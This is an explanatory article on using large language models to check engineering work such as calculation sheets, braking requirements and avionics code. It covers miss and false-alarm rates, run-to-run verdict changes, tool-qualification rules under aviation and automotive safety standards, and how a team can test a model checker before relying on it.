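# Language models as checkers in safety-critical engineering: when an error-prone verifier can be relied on

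## What an engineering check does and how a language model can fail at it

In safety-critical engineering, such as the design of reactor piping, car braking software or aircraft frames, a mistake can injure or kill people. Engineers produce calculations, drawings, code and written requirements, and a second person normally checks these for errors before anyone builds from them. Some firms now give part of that job to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. For instance, *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (Zhou, Towey and Chen, 2026) describes a pair of model-based programs at the Chinese carmaker NIO. One extracts testable rules from written security requirements, and the other compares the source code of a car's WiFi system with those rules.

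A checker here is a person, program or language model that examines a piece of engineering work and either passes or flags it. The work has a defect if it departs from a requirement in a way the check is meant to find.

### Why the author does not check alone

Suppose a supplier's data sheet gives the load on a steel bracket as 9,000 pounds-force. The engineer types 9,000 into a calculation sheet cell that expects newtons, divides by a cross-section of 300 square millimetres and gets a stress of 30 megapascals, well below the allowable 120. But a pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the real stress is about 133 megapascals and the bracket is too weak.

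The arithmetic on the sheet is correct. An engineer who rereads his own sheet tends to repeat the assumption that the load was in newtons, and redoing the calculation gives 30 again. To find the error, someone has to go back to the supplier's document, or estimate the stress another way and question why the bracket comes out so lightly loaded.

Some regulators require this second look. A US rule for nuclear plants, reprinted for Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors in *Design Control* by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, requires people other than the original designers to verify a design, though they may work for the same organisation. The rule covers stress analysis, among other work, and accepts a design review, an alternative or simplified calculation, or a suitable test programme. NRC guidance adds that the verifier should not be the designer's immediate supervisor, and should not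 have prescribed a single design approach or ruled out certain options beforehand. The worry is presumably that whoever fixed the approach will miss the same problems as the designer. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) also wants a checker who is not the designer, and wants that person to confirm that the design is technically adequate and fit for its use, which goes well beyond checking the drafting.

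### Four outcomes

A check that ends in "pass" or "flag" can turn out in four ways, depending on whether the work really has a defect.

| | The sheet has a defect | The sheet is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **The checker flags it** | Defect found: the author corrects the load before anyone makes the bracket | False alarm: engineers spend time on a sheet that needed no change |
| **The checker passes it** | Miss: the weak bracket goes forward | Correct pass: work continues |

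A miss is a defective item that the checker passes. A false alarm is a sound item that the checker flags. The table counts verdicts on whole sheets, so if a checker flags the bracket sheet for untidy rounding but overlooks the pounds, its verdict still counts in the top-left cell, even though it didn't find the defect.

The number of misses and false alarms depends on both the checker and the defect rate, the share of items that are defective before the check. Suppose that 200 sheets arrive with a defect rate of 5%, and that the checker misses a fifth of the defective sheets and flags a tenth of the sound ones. It catches 8 of the 10 defective sheets and passes 2. It also flags 19 of the 190 sound ones, so most of its 27 flags are false alarms. Its verdict is right on 179 sheets, or 89.5%. A checker that passed every sheet unread would be right on 190, or 95%, while catching no defects, so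 a single accuracy figure is nearly useless for judging a checker here.

"Miss" and "false alarm" are also safer than the statistical terms, because "false positive" is used in opposite senses. In medical testing it means a false alarm, but in research on grading language models' answers it often means a miss. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, define a false positive as a wrong answer that the grader accepts. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether code met a written requirement, and counted a false positive when a model accepted buggy code.

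Some papers use "positive" in two opposite senses. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, had language models judge whether C programs were free of memory and overflow errors. They define "positive" as the program satisfying the property, but score and discuss the results as though it meant that the tool had found a bug. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 they report 4 false negatives and 354 false positives. If "positive" means a bug found, the model missed only 4 of 1,266 defective programs. Under the stated definition, it passed 354 of 1,520 defective programs, which would be alarming. Their scoring formula and their remarks on bug detection make the first reading almost certainly the right one, but a reader who trusted the stated definition would mistake a very low miss rate for a high one.

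### What kind of verdict a language model gives

A calculator returns the same result for the same numbers. A model checker, a program that works through every state that a formal description of a system can reach, should likewise return the same verdict on the same property. Some model checkers are sound, which means that, within their stated assumptions, they never report that a property holds when it does not. A sound tool that receives 9,000 newtons as the load will therefore prove the bracket adequate even if that figure is wrong. It may also raise false alarms or stop without an answer. The way a language model produces a verdict does not rule out any kind of miss, including the kind that a sound tool excludes.

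The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. The word "pass" is produced the same way, often after written reasoning, so an early draw can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how readily the software draws less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so one might expect the same verdict every time.

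Setting the temperature to zero mostly stops some models from changing their verdicts between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared temperatures of 1.0 and zero on 29 questions. The rate of changed verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both are small, older models. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran the same comparisons ten times on newer models, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero, and found flip rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

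The suspected causes lie in the machines that serve the model. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum, and that order can depend on which other customers' requests the server handles in the same batch. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch too. Hardware also differs between servers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digits could be enough to change which one the model picks. Ayyagari treats these causes as hypotheses and did not test them. A checker with a low flip rate can still be inaccurate, since one that passes everything never changes its verdict.

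Average scores hide these changes. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 decide which of two answers was better on 500 prompts, at temperature zero, and then repeated the run unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between win, tie and loss. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved one way and 49 the other, so they nearly cancelled. Three possible outcomes leave more room for change than a choice between pass and flag, and the changes were concentrated where the model had little preference. On a rerun, 43.4% of tied prompts changed, against about 5% of those with a clear winner. Still, an engineer checking a single sheet can learn little from a steady benchmark score about whether the verdict on that sheet would repeat.

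Meta's *Jagged Judges* (2026) found a narrower range. Nine frontier models changed their verdicts 2–9% of the time when a question was repeated, a random string was added to the instructions, or the order of two arguments was swapped. The test used items on which models were likely to be uncertain, so verdicts on routine items may change less often.

Most of these experiments test how models grade prose and chat answers. Searching code for security vulnerabilities is closer to engineering, and the results there look even less stable. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that no model gave consistent results over three identical runs, although Gemini came close. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library. A typical run reported one of five known vulnerabilities, and all ten runs together reported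 four, so whether the model missed a given vulnerability depended largely on the run. No run reported the fifth, and repeating the scan does not help with a vulnerability that the model misses every time.

#### Wording

A language model's error rates also depend on its instructions, so a quoted rate applies to a particular prompt. Changing the prompt can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Jin and Chen gave GPT-4o short Python programs from a standard benchmark, together with the requirement for each. When asked only for a yes or no, the model accepted 3.7% of the buggy programs and rejected 35.9% of the correct ones. When also asked to explain its answer, it accepted none of the buggy programs and rejected 74.1% of the correct ones. The shift was smaller in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a newer model. On a second benchmark, a prompt that asked for an explanation and a repair lowered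 the share of buggy programs it accepted from 2.4% to 0.6% and raised the share of correct programs it rejected from 26.2% to 36.0%.

#### Answering when it should not

A checker abstains when it gives no verdict, and the item then goes to another check. Established verification tools often do this. On the 2,786 cases that Li and Song used, CPAchecker left 247 undecided and UAutomizer left 895, and neither gave a wrong answer. A third tool, Symbiotic, left 301 undecided and still got two wrong, so abstaining does not by itself make a tool sound. The language models gave a definite answer in every case, and Sonnet 4.6 was wrong in 358 and GPT-5.4 in 395.

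Asking a model to abstain does not reliably work. *EARS* (2026) summarises results from an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, on which even strong reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often answered when they should have abstained. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared such models with ordinary instruction-following ones on questions that lacked necessary information. The reasoning models abstained less well, even though they tended to identify the gap early in their written steps. If the bracket sheet gave a load without a unit, the right response would be "cannot tell", but a model might assume newtons and continue. The NIO programs are designed to prevent this. The first records a contradictory or vague requirement as an issue instead of turning it into a rule, and in the wider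 analysis Zhou and colleagues report 75 such issues among 222 items.

#### Fluency

It is misleading to judge a language model's check by how well the model explains it, as people partly do with a colleague's check. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models had given for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an example of an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the model faulted the code for breaking a requirement that nobody had written.

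A correct verdict doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was good. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) audited, stage by stage, the reasoning that models wrote while looking for vulnerabilities, and found flaws about as common behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones. Having a second model review the explanation may not solve this. In one case from the paper, a language model that graded the reasoning as a whole rated it free of errors, while a mechanical consistency check found a contradiction in it. So a clear, confident paragraph on why the bracket sheet is acceptable gives an engineer little evidence that it is.

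### Human checkers miss things too

None of this disqualifies the model, because the engineers who would work with it also miss defects. The measured rates appear later, in the discussion of how to keep engineers' own checking effective. At NIO, the model-based program flagged a password policy that required uppercase letters, lowercase letters, digits and special characters but gave an example that broke the rule. The contradiction had gone unnoticed for more than a year. The companion program found a high-priority fault in code that had already passed its tests. This is a company's account of its own tool, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure how many defects the tool missed. The examples show that such a checker can catch defects that people or tests have missed, but not how often it does so.

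An error-prone checker may therefore still be worth having, depending on the answers to three questions. The first is whether it can find defects that the existing checks miss without raising more false alarms than the engineers can handle. The second is how its errors combine with those of the other checks, since two checkers who miss the defects in exactly the same sheets catch no more together than one would alone. The third is what someone must be able to guarantee before engineers check less because the model has passed a sheet.

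## Deciding what the model's verdict may change

A checker that misses a fifth of the defective sheets can make a project safer if an engineer still reads every sheet, but less safe if the engineer stops reading them. The difference is how much credit the project takes for the check, meaning how much other checking it uses this check to justify cutting. A project can judge whether an error rate is good enough only after it has decided how much credit to take.

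### One checker in four roles

The earlier invented figures apply to every row of the table. Of 200 items, 10 are defective, and the model misses 2 of these and raises 19 false alarms.

| Role | What the 2 misses lead to | What the 19 false alarms lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Extra check on sheets that an engineer also checks in full | The project is where it would have been without the model | Engineers look again at 19 sound sheets |
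| Filter that dismisses another tool's alarms | The project discards 2 defects that the other tool had found | Engineers read 19 spurious alarms, which they would have read anyway |
| Replacement for the engineer's check | 2 defective sheets go forward, and nobody else looks for the defects | Someone has to settle 19 flags, and the engineer who used to check has left the process |
| Gate that admits AI-generated sheets | 2 defective sheets enter the project although no person has written or checked them | The generator tries again, or a person writes the sheet |

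When the model is used as an extra check, it can only add work. If the engineer missed one of the 10 defective sheets, the model either flags it or the defect stays missed, as it would have without the model. The outcome gets worse only if engineers read less carefully because they know a model will check after them, or if someone introduces an error into a sound sheet in response to a false alarm. The NIO program that found a fault in code after testing was used as an extra check.

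A model can be used to filter out spurious alarms from static analysers, which examine code without running it and can raise many more alarms than there are defects. The items the model checks are now alarms, and passing one means dismissing it. With the figures above, the model dismisses 173 alarms and leaves 27 for the engineers. Its false alarms are now the spurious alarms it keeps, and they add almost no work because the engineers would have read all 200 without the filter. Its misses are much worse than before, since each one discards a defect the analyser had already found. The analyser and filter together are therefore unsound, even if the analyser alone is sound.

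Whether replacing an engineer's check with the model's does harm depends on how good the engineer's check was. If the engineer missed one defective sheet in 10 and the model misses two, twice as many weak brackets go forward. A less careful engineer could miss more than the model does, so a project needs to know both miss rates. It also has to decide who judges whether the model's flags are right. If the sheet's author does, someone who typed pounds-force into a newton cell will be judging a flag about their own error.

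A gate has the same miss rate, but the number of defects it lets through also depends on the defect rate, which may be unknown. If 60 of the 200 generated sheets were defective instead of 10, the same checker would let 12 through. Retries make this worse, because each time the generator resubmits after a rejection, the checker has another chance to miss a defect. The arithmetic for retries appears later, with the other combinations of checks.

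The model's role can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If a manager shortens the engineer's review after six months of clean verdicts from the model, an extra check has partly replaced that review, with no new evidence to support the change.

### How aviation standards grade a tool

Aviation has the most explicit rules on credit. The US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly publish DO-178C, on airborne software, and DO-330, on tool qualification. Tool qualification is the documented process by which a safety standard allows a project to rely on a tool's output. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts both documents as a way to show compliance, though not the only way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) refers applicants to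 the same section of DO-178C in its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

Many tools need no qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper without official force, lists the exemptions. One covers a tool that the project does not use to show compliance with any objective of the standard, so an extra check is exempt. Another covers a tool whose output someone verifies independently. For a tool that can only overlook errors, this verification has to confirm the activity that the tool cuts or automates.

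That condition makes the second exemption nearly useless for a checker's passes. An engineer can verify a flag by looking at the place it points to, but can verify a pass only by searching the item for defects, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

For everything else, DO-178C has three criteria, which the consultant Frédéric Pothon sets out in *Dissimilar tools* (2015), a paper on using two different tools for one job. Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that it could insert an error. Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates verification and could miss an error, if the project also uses its output to justify cutting other verification or cutting a development process that could affect the software. Criterion 3 covers a tool that could miss an error but whose output isn't used to justify such cuts.

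The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). Software is at level A if its failure could be catastrophic, and at level D if the effect would be minor.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion 1:** could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| **Criterion 2:** could miss an error, and justifies cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
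| **Criterion 3:** could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the most demanding, with 76 objectives against 14 for TQL-5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software.

The same program can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending only on the credit the project claims. Suppose a static analyser checks code against a coding standard. Criterion 3 applies if the project takes credit only for the code following the standard, but criterion 2 applies if it also drops some tests because the analyser found nothing. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that this is because DO-178C relies on several verification filters in a row. A criterion 2 claim removes one of them, on the argument that the tool is thorough enough to make it unnecessary.

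At levels A and B, this claim raises the requirement from TQL-5 to TQL-4, which is a large step for a language model. TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box and requires no evidence about its development, whereas TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does, more detail on its architecture, and verification that it meets its requirements. Such a description would be hard, perhaps impossible, to write for a general-purpose language model. Pothon notes that a project without the evidence for TQL-4 can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 if it limits the credit to the data that the tool itself verifies.

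A gate moves the main qualification requirement from the generator to the checker. A program that writes level A source code would need TQL-1 if nobody verified the code. If a qualified tool verifies it, the generator needs no qualification and the verifying tool may need only TQL-5. In Pothon's analysis, this saves less work than it seems to, because the project can't use an unqualified generator to justify less testing, and the verifying tool has to cover every objective for source code, including compliance with the detailed requirements and the architecture. Worst-case execution time and stack usage need further work.

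If neither the generator nor the gate is qualified, using them together earns no credit. Pothon's formula for several unqualified tools is "n x 0 = 0 for any n". He adds that such tools may still help find errors, which is the role of an extra check. These are his own views, since the Forum could not agree on a paper about the subject.

### A braking example under two other standards

Car makers use ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. In its 2018 edition, part 8 has a clause on confidence in software tools. It applies where an activity that the standard requires relies on a tool working correctly and nobody examines or verifies the relevant output. The project then rates each use of the tool in steps:

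1. Tool impact is TI1 if the project can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related item nor leave one undetected. Otherwise it is TI2.
2. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the project will prevent or detect the tool's wrong output, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise.
3. The tool confidence level follows from these. TI1 or TD1 gives TCL1, which needs no qualification. TI2 with TD2 gives TCL2, and TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3.

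The name is misleading, because TCL3 marks the uses that need the most evidence.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts offline tools into classes. The output of a T1 tool cannot contribute to the executable code, even indirectly. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can fail to reveal a defect but cannot directly create one. The output of a T3 tool, such as a compiler, can contribute to the code.

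An invented set of 400 requirements for a brake controller can illustrate how the model's role changes the result. The controller must release pressure within 50 milliseconds when a wheel locks (requirement 112) and hold pressure for 80 milliseconds after any fault in a wheel-speed sensor (requirement 287). A dead sensor can make a rotating wheel look locked, and then the controller cannot meet both requirements. A language model checks the set for such contradictions.

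At first, two engineers review all 400 requirements as before and then read the model's flags. No required activity relies on the model, so the project can argue that the ISO clause does not apply. If a cautious team rates the model anyway, it would probably choose TI2, because the model can overlook an error, and TD1, because the engineers review every requirement themselves. That combination gives TCL1, which requires no qualification. If the model also proposes new wording, the engineers have to review the requirements after the edit, because otherwise the model could introduce an error that nobody reads.

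Then the project drops the engineers' search for contradictions and relies on the model's. The impact is still TI2, but the team now has to say what else would catch the clash between requirements 112 and 287. Tests may miss it, because testing each requirement separately never creates both conditions at once. Vehicle trials might catch it if somebody thinks to disconnect a sensor at the right moment. Without a better argument, the detection rating is TD3, which gives TCL3.

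ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, and braking functions often have requirements at D, the most demanding grade. For a tool rated TCL3 at that grade, the standard most strongly recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard. A general-purpose language model has no such development record, so validation is the realistic option. The team would have to show that the model meets stated requirements for this purpose and analyse any malfunctions that occur during validation.

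The model is a T2 tool under the IEC standard whether it adds a check or replaces one, because in both uses it supports verification and cannot directly create an error in the code. Some teams may prefer T1, because the standard's examples of T1 include requirements support tools that generate no code, but that description fits an editor better than a reviewer. The two uses differ under a separate duty to assess how far the project relies on a T2 or T3 tool and how the tool's failures could affect the software.

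For aircraft brakes under DO-178C, using the model as an extra check would need no qualification. Using it as a replacement would fall under tool qualification criterion 3, or under criterion 2 if the team also cut tests because of the model's verdict.

### Where a language model strains qualification

On paper, TQL-5 suits a commercial language model well because the user can meet it without any data from the vendor. The difficulties are in what the user has to supply.

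The user first writes operational requirements, which state what the tool must do in this project, and shows that the tool meets them where it will run. The user also has to validate that these requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed. This is feasible for a coding-standard checker, because the requirements can list the rules, but nobody can list every way in which two of 400 braking requirements might contradict each other. A narrower requirement, such as "flag every time limit that has no unit", is easy to test, but a short script could then do the job. Passing a test also proves less than usual, because the model's verdict can change between identical runs.

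The second demand is a fixed configuration, which means the user has to identify the tool's version and settings. As Pothon describes DO-330, a project can reuse an earlier qualification unchanged only if the tool's version, operational requirements and environment are the same. If the tool changes, the project has to analyse what to verify again. For a language model, the configuration should include the prompt, the temperature and any documents that the software adds to the prompt. The prompt matters because the error rates that Jin and Chen measured changed a lot with its wording. The vendor of a hosted model controls much of the rest and can withdraw a version. A company that runs an openly downloadable model on its own machines can keep most of the configuration fixed, but the model may be a weaker checker.

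DO-330 also introduced an objective, at every qualification level, to analyse how the tool's known problems affect the operational requirements. A compiler vendor can publish a list of these problems, with the construct, the version and the resulting wrong code for each. A language model's misses don't form such a list, because they vary with the wording and from run to run. The nearest substitute is a measured miss rate for each type of defect, but the user can't tell from a rate which braking requirement to look at again.

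Conventional verification tools have trouble with safety standards too. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) lists compliance with these standards among the challenges still open for a model checker after 16 years of development.

Neither of the two possible routes to more credit looks easy for a language model. In one, described by Pothon, a project could qualify a tool at TQL-5 and then record its service history. If some later verification activity never detects an error, the project can propose to drop that activity and use the history to support TQL-4. A new version of a language model would put that history in doubt. A later check that finds nothing is also weak evidence if the engineers had come to trust the model and barely looked.

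The other route, in Pothon's paper on paired tools, is to qualify two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4. The project would have to show that the tools share no components that could cause the same error in both. That would be hard to show for two language models trained on much of the same public text.

### The new aviation rules for AI

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, is writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the committee's page at EUROCAE now gives 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the standard as still under development, and Tan's *Dependable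 AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) calls it a draft.

Publication would probably not help someone who wants to qualify a checker, because EUROCAE describes the scope as AI embedded in aerial vehicles and ground equipment. A model that reviews requirements in a design office is embedded in neither.

EASA's 2024 concept paper has a similar focus. According to Tan's summary, it divides AI applications into those that assist a person and those that work in a team with one, based on the AI's function and the authority its user keeps. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for AI trustworthiness, which is not binding until EASA adopts it. The concept paper deals mainly with AI applications and their machine-learning parts, and does not replace tool qualification. A developer of airborne software who wants certification credit for a language model's review therefore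 still has to follow DO-178C and DO-330.

### Classifying the use by its risk

Some researchers have proposed schemes specifically for language models. In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for SAE's annual congress in April, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses across the engineering lifecycle by the model's autonomy, its impact and the observability of its output. They compare the safeguards for each use with those engineers already use for conventional automation. They conclude that the models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of development risk without suitable safeguards. They also warn that engineers may rely on a model too much or reject it without good reason.

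A scheme with only the first two of these axes shows why the third matters. In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) divide autonomy into four levels, from a model that only assists to one whose output is used without supervision. They combine this with low, medium or high impact to get a risk level. For example, they consider a requirements checker that flags problems and suggests new wording. Its autonomy is at the second-lowest level because the user has to approve every change, and its impact is medium because requirements shape later decisions. They rate the risk as low, reasoning that the user stays in charge and would notice any deviation immediately.

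That reasoning holds for the changes that the checker proposes, but not for its misses. If the checker misses the clash between requirements 112 and 287, the user has nothing to approve and no reason to notice the clash. Whether this matters depends on whether engineers still search for contradictions themselves, which the example doesn't specify. If they don't, the checker's pass is used without supervision, which is the highest autonomy level. Otten and colleagues rate highly autonomous uses that directly affect verification results as high risk, so their grid can give the right answer if the team rates the checker's passes as well as its flags. An observability axis should make the passes harder to overlook if it measures how easily someone can see that an output is wrong, because a miss, unlike a false alarm, gives an engineer nothing to review.

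### Assigning a regime to each unit of work

Puxue Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, divides a workflow into units small enough for one arrangement to suit the whole unit. His framework assigns each unit one of six regimes, without using a risk scale.

| Regime | What the AI system does | What the regime guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Produces the work, which a deterministic program admits or rejects | Every admitted item meets an approved formal rule, if the program is sound |
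| B | Produces the work, which a statistically calibrated gate admits or rejects | A limit on the error rate among admitted items, and a minimum share admitted, for a stated population |
| C[assist] | Gives labelled advice to an authorised person | That person produced the work or made the decision |
| C[adjudicate] | Drafts the work | Nothing goes out without an authorised person's recorded acceptance |
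| D | Nothing, because an established deterministic tool does the work | No AI output replaces that tool's output |
| E | Nothing, and usually people do the work | No AI output contributes |

The regimes are considered in a fixed order. A unit goes to D if an established tool already does the job and AI would add no justified value. It goes to E if AI cannot contribute or is not allowed to. If AI may contribute but its output may not become the deliverable, the unit goes to C[assist]. A remaining unit can go to A or B only if the verifying program or the calibrated gate already exists and is supported by evidence. Otherwise, it goes to C[adjudicate]. A planned program counts as a target and provides no guarantee in the meantime.

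Tan does not rank the regimes, because they offer different kinds of guarantees. Regime A gives certainty about a formal rule, but the rule may be narrow. Regime C only settles who decides and leaves a record of it. An authorised engineer can still accept a wrong answer, and the AI's advice may make that more likely.

The framework is mostly about work that AI produces, but it also fits a checker if the verdict is treated as the product. When engineers review the braking requirements themselves and read the model's flags, the unit is C[assist]. When the model replaces the review, its finding of "no contradictions" becomes the deliverable. The project then needs either a deterministic program that can settle the question, which would make the model's opinion redundant, or a statistically calibrated gate. Without either, the unit falls to C[adjudicate], where an engineer has to accept the finding.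 The engineer can justify accepting it only by looking for contradictions, so most of the saving disappears. Applied this way, the framework leads to roughly the same conclusion as DO-178C, that engineers can use the model for advice immediately but can't let it replace their review until someone has produced evidence for its verdict.

A unit that has been assigned a regime may still not be ready for use. If an obligation lacks evidence, for instance because nobody has named the authorised engineer, the existing process continues without AI. The regime and the readiness status apply to a particular version of the record, so a change in the requirement or in people's authority can mean reassessing them. Tan has applied the scheme to one workflow, a 17-unit structural analysis of a wing spar, and does not claim that a workflow is sound whenever its units are.

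Dividing the work can also cause a check to be missed. Suppose a script verifies that every braking requirement has a unit of measurement and a unique number, while the project tells engineers to concentrate on clarity and completeness. Both measures are sensible, but neither covers contradictions, and engineers who used to notice them in passing may no longer look for them. Tan therefore requires evidence that the separate checks together cover everything that must be checked. Calculation generally can't supply this evidence, so someone with authority has to examine and approve the division.

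## Measuring misses and false alarms

A published error rate is rarely enough to justify relying on a language model, because it applies to someone else's prompt, model version and documents. A team that wants a model to check its calculation sheets has to run its own test on both sheets with known defects and sound sheets.

### Choosing the defects

The team first lists the classes of defect the check has to find. For stress calculations, these might be wrong units, mistyped numbers, formulas used outside their range, missing load cases and contradictions with the drawing. The team also rates the severity of each defect by what would happen if it reached the finished part.

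An overall detection rate can hide large differences between types of defect. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports that a model given one general prompt found 11 of 27 defects planted in medical manuscripts. It found 5 of the 6 errors in naming reporting frameworks but only 1 of the 9 breaches of style conventions, so a different mix of defects would have changed the overall rate.

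Numerical slips and reasoning mistakes belong in separate classes. *EngTrace* (2025) describes a test with 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual defects planted in worked engineering solutions. Each conceptual defect misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing a digit. Four language models acting as judges labelled at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors. A test made only of digit slips would not have revealed this weakness.

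Past defects from the team's own review comments and change notices are the most realistic test material, but there are seldom enough of them, and they include only defects that somebody eventually found. The team can fill the gaps with seeded defects, which are known defects it places in sound work to see whether the checker finds them. The seeded sheets have to stay out of the live project, or a forgotten seed could end up in a real bracket.

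Seeded defects may be easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on code that describes digital circuits. For 42 of the designs, it included both a real bug, left by a code-writing model, and a seeded one, made by changing a single operator. Across all 12 models, the reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the seeded bug in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests this is because a seeded bug changes one visible token, while a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right.

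The gap between seeded and past defects looks wider in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026), which seeded defects in 47 software design documents. Four review set-ups found 79–88% of the seeded defects that a reader could see in the document itself. The same set-ups found only 3 to 5 of 11 past defects that developers had later corrected. Eleven is too few for a firm comparison, and the past defects may have been of a different kind, but a team should still report its results on past and seeded defects separately. If the model does worse on past defects, the seeded rate is too optimistic to use.

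### Adding sound work and hiding the answers

The sound sheets measure false alarms, and corrected versions of the defective sheets make good sound sheets. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) used this approach on four long contracts and specifications. Models read each document once with four contradictions between distant sections and once without them. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, a model that flags both has probably not found the contradictions. Mahmud's 114 pairs of buggy and correct circuits work the same way. Each model saw only one circuit of a pair at a time, without file names or comments that might reveal the answer.

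A test in which half the sheets are defective can measure both error rates, but it can't be used to predict what share of flags will be right in daily use. Only 8 of the hypothetical checker's 27 flags on ordinary sheets were right, but 80 of its 90 flags would be right in a test with 100 defective and 100 sound sheets.

Some of the supposedly sound sheets may contain defects too. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) injected vulnerabilities into code from GitHub and assumed that the original code had none, so when a model found a genuine older vulnerability, it was counted as a false alarm. An engineer should check every flag on a "sound" sheet before the team counts it as a false alarm. The paper also warns that injected code may differ in style from the code around it, and a model could react to the style instead of the vulnerability.

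In testing, the checker should also receive exactly the documents it will have in use. Some of Farrag's seeded defects contradicted a requirement stated only in the conversation in which the design was drafted, and Farrag had selected them because the document alone did not reveal them. A model found them in 1 of 423 attempts when it read only the document, and in 416 of 423 when it also had the conversation. Likewise, if a test on the bracket sheet includes the supplier's data sheet but the daily workflow doesn't, the measured miss rate will be too low.

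### Running the checker and scoring its flags

The team should settle the prompt on one set of sheets, then use separate sheets to test the exact configuration it intends to use, including the surrounding software. Suppose ten prompts each have a true miss rate of 10%, and the team tries each on 29 defects. If their misses were unrelated, there would be a 38% chance that at least one prompt missed nothing, and the team would naturally pick that one, even though its true miss rate is still 10%. The error from choosing and measuring on the same data can also be small. When Mahmud chose the best trio of models with hindsight, its majority vote was right 98.2% of the time, against 97.4% when the choice and the measurement used different data.

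Each sheet should go through the checker several times, because the verdict may change between runs. The team should keep the raw output of every run so that it can audit the results. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, audited the records of 900 review sessions and found that the scoring had counted 14 failed calls (timeouts, crashes or unreadable output) as reviews with no findings. In one batch, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song dropped the batch because he could not confirm that the findings were the model's unedited output.

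Song also excluded failed calls, which is reasonable for a study of how well a model performs in the reviews it completes. A team testing a whole workflow should include them and record what its software does after each one. If a timeout produces an empty list of findings and the software therefore passes a defective sheet, the team should count a miss.

Because a checker can flag a defective sheet for the wrong reason, the team should record both the verdict and whether the explanation names the defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes, in which a language model read the reason for each rejection. Of 46 defects that the reviewing model rejected, it rejected 44 for the right reason. Mahmud found one much worse case, Llama 3.3 70B, which labelled 74%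 of the buggy circuits as buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them.

Deciding whether an explanation names the defect takes judgement, and whoever does it can be wrong as well. Farrag gave this job to three language models and tested them with two kinds of control. One was a set of findings written to match a real defect, of which the judges recognised 3,362 out of 3,384. The other was a set of sham defects that nobody had put in the documents, and the judges credited reviewers with finding 26 out of 2,256. With these two rates, a standard formula corrects the result:

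corrected find rate = (p − f) / (s − f)

Here p is the share of defects that the judges count as found, s is the share of matching findings that they recognise, and f is the share of shams that they credit. Farrag's judges were accurate enough that the correction changed little. But a judge with s = 90% and f = 10% would report a find rate of 10% for a checker that found nothing, and the formula would correct this to zero.

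### How many defects the test needs

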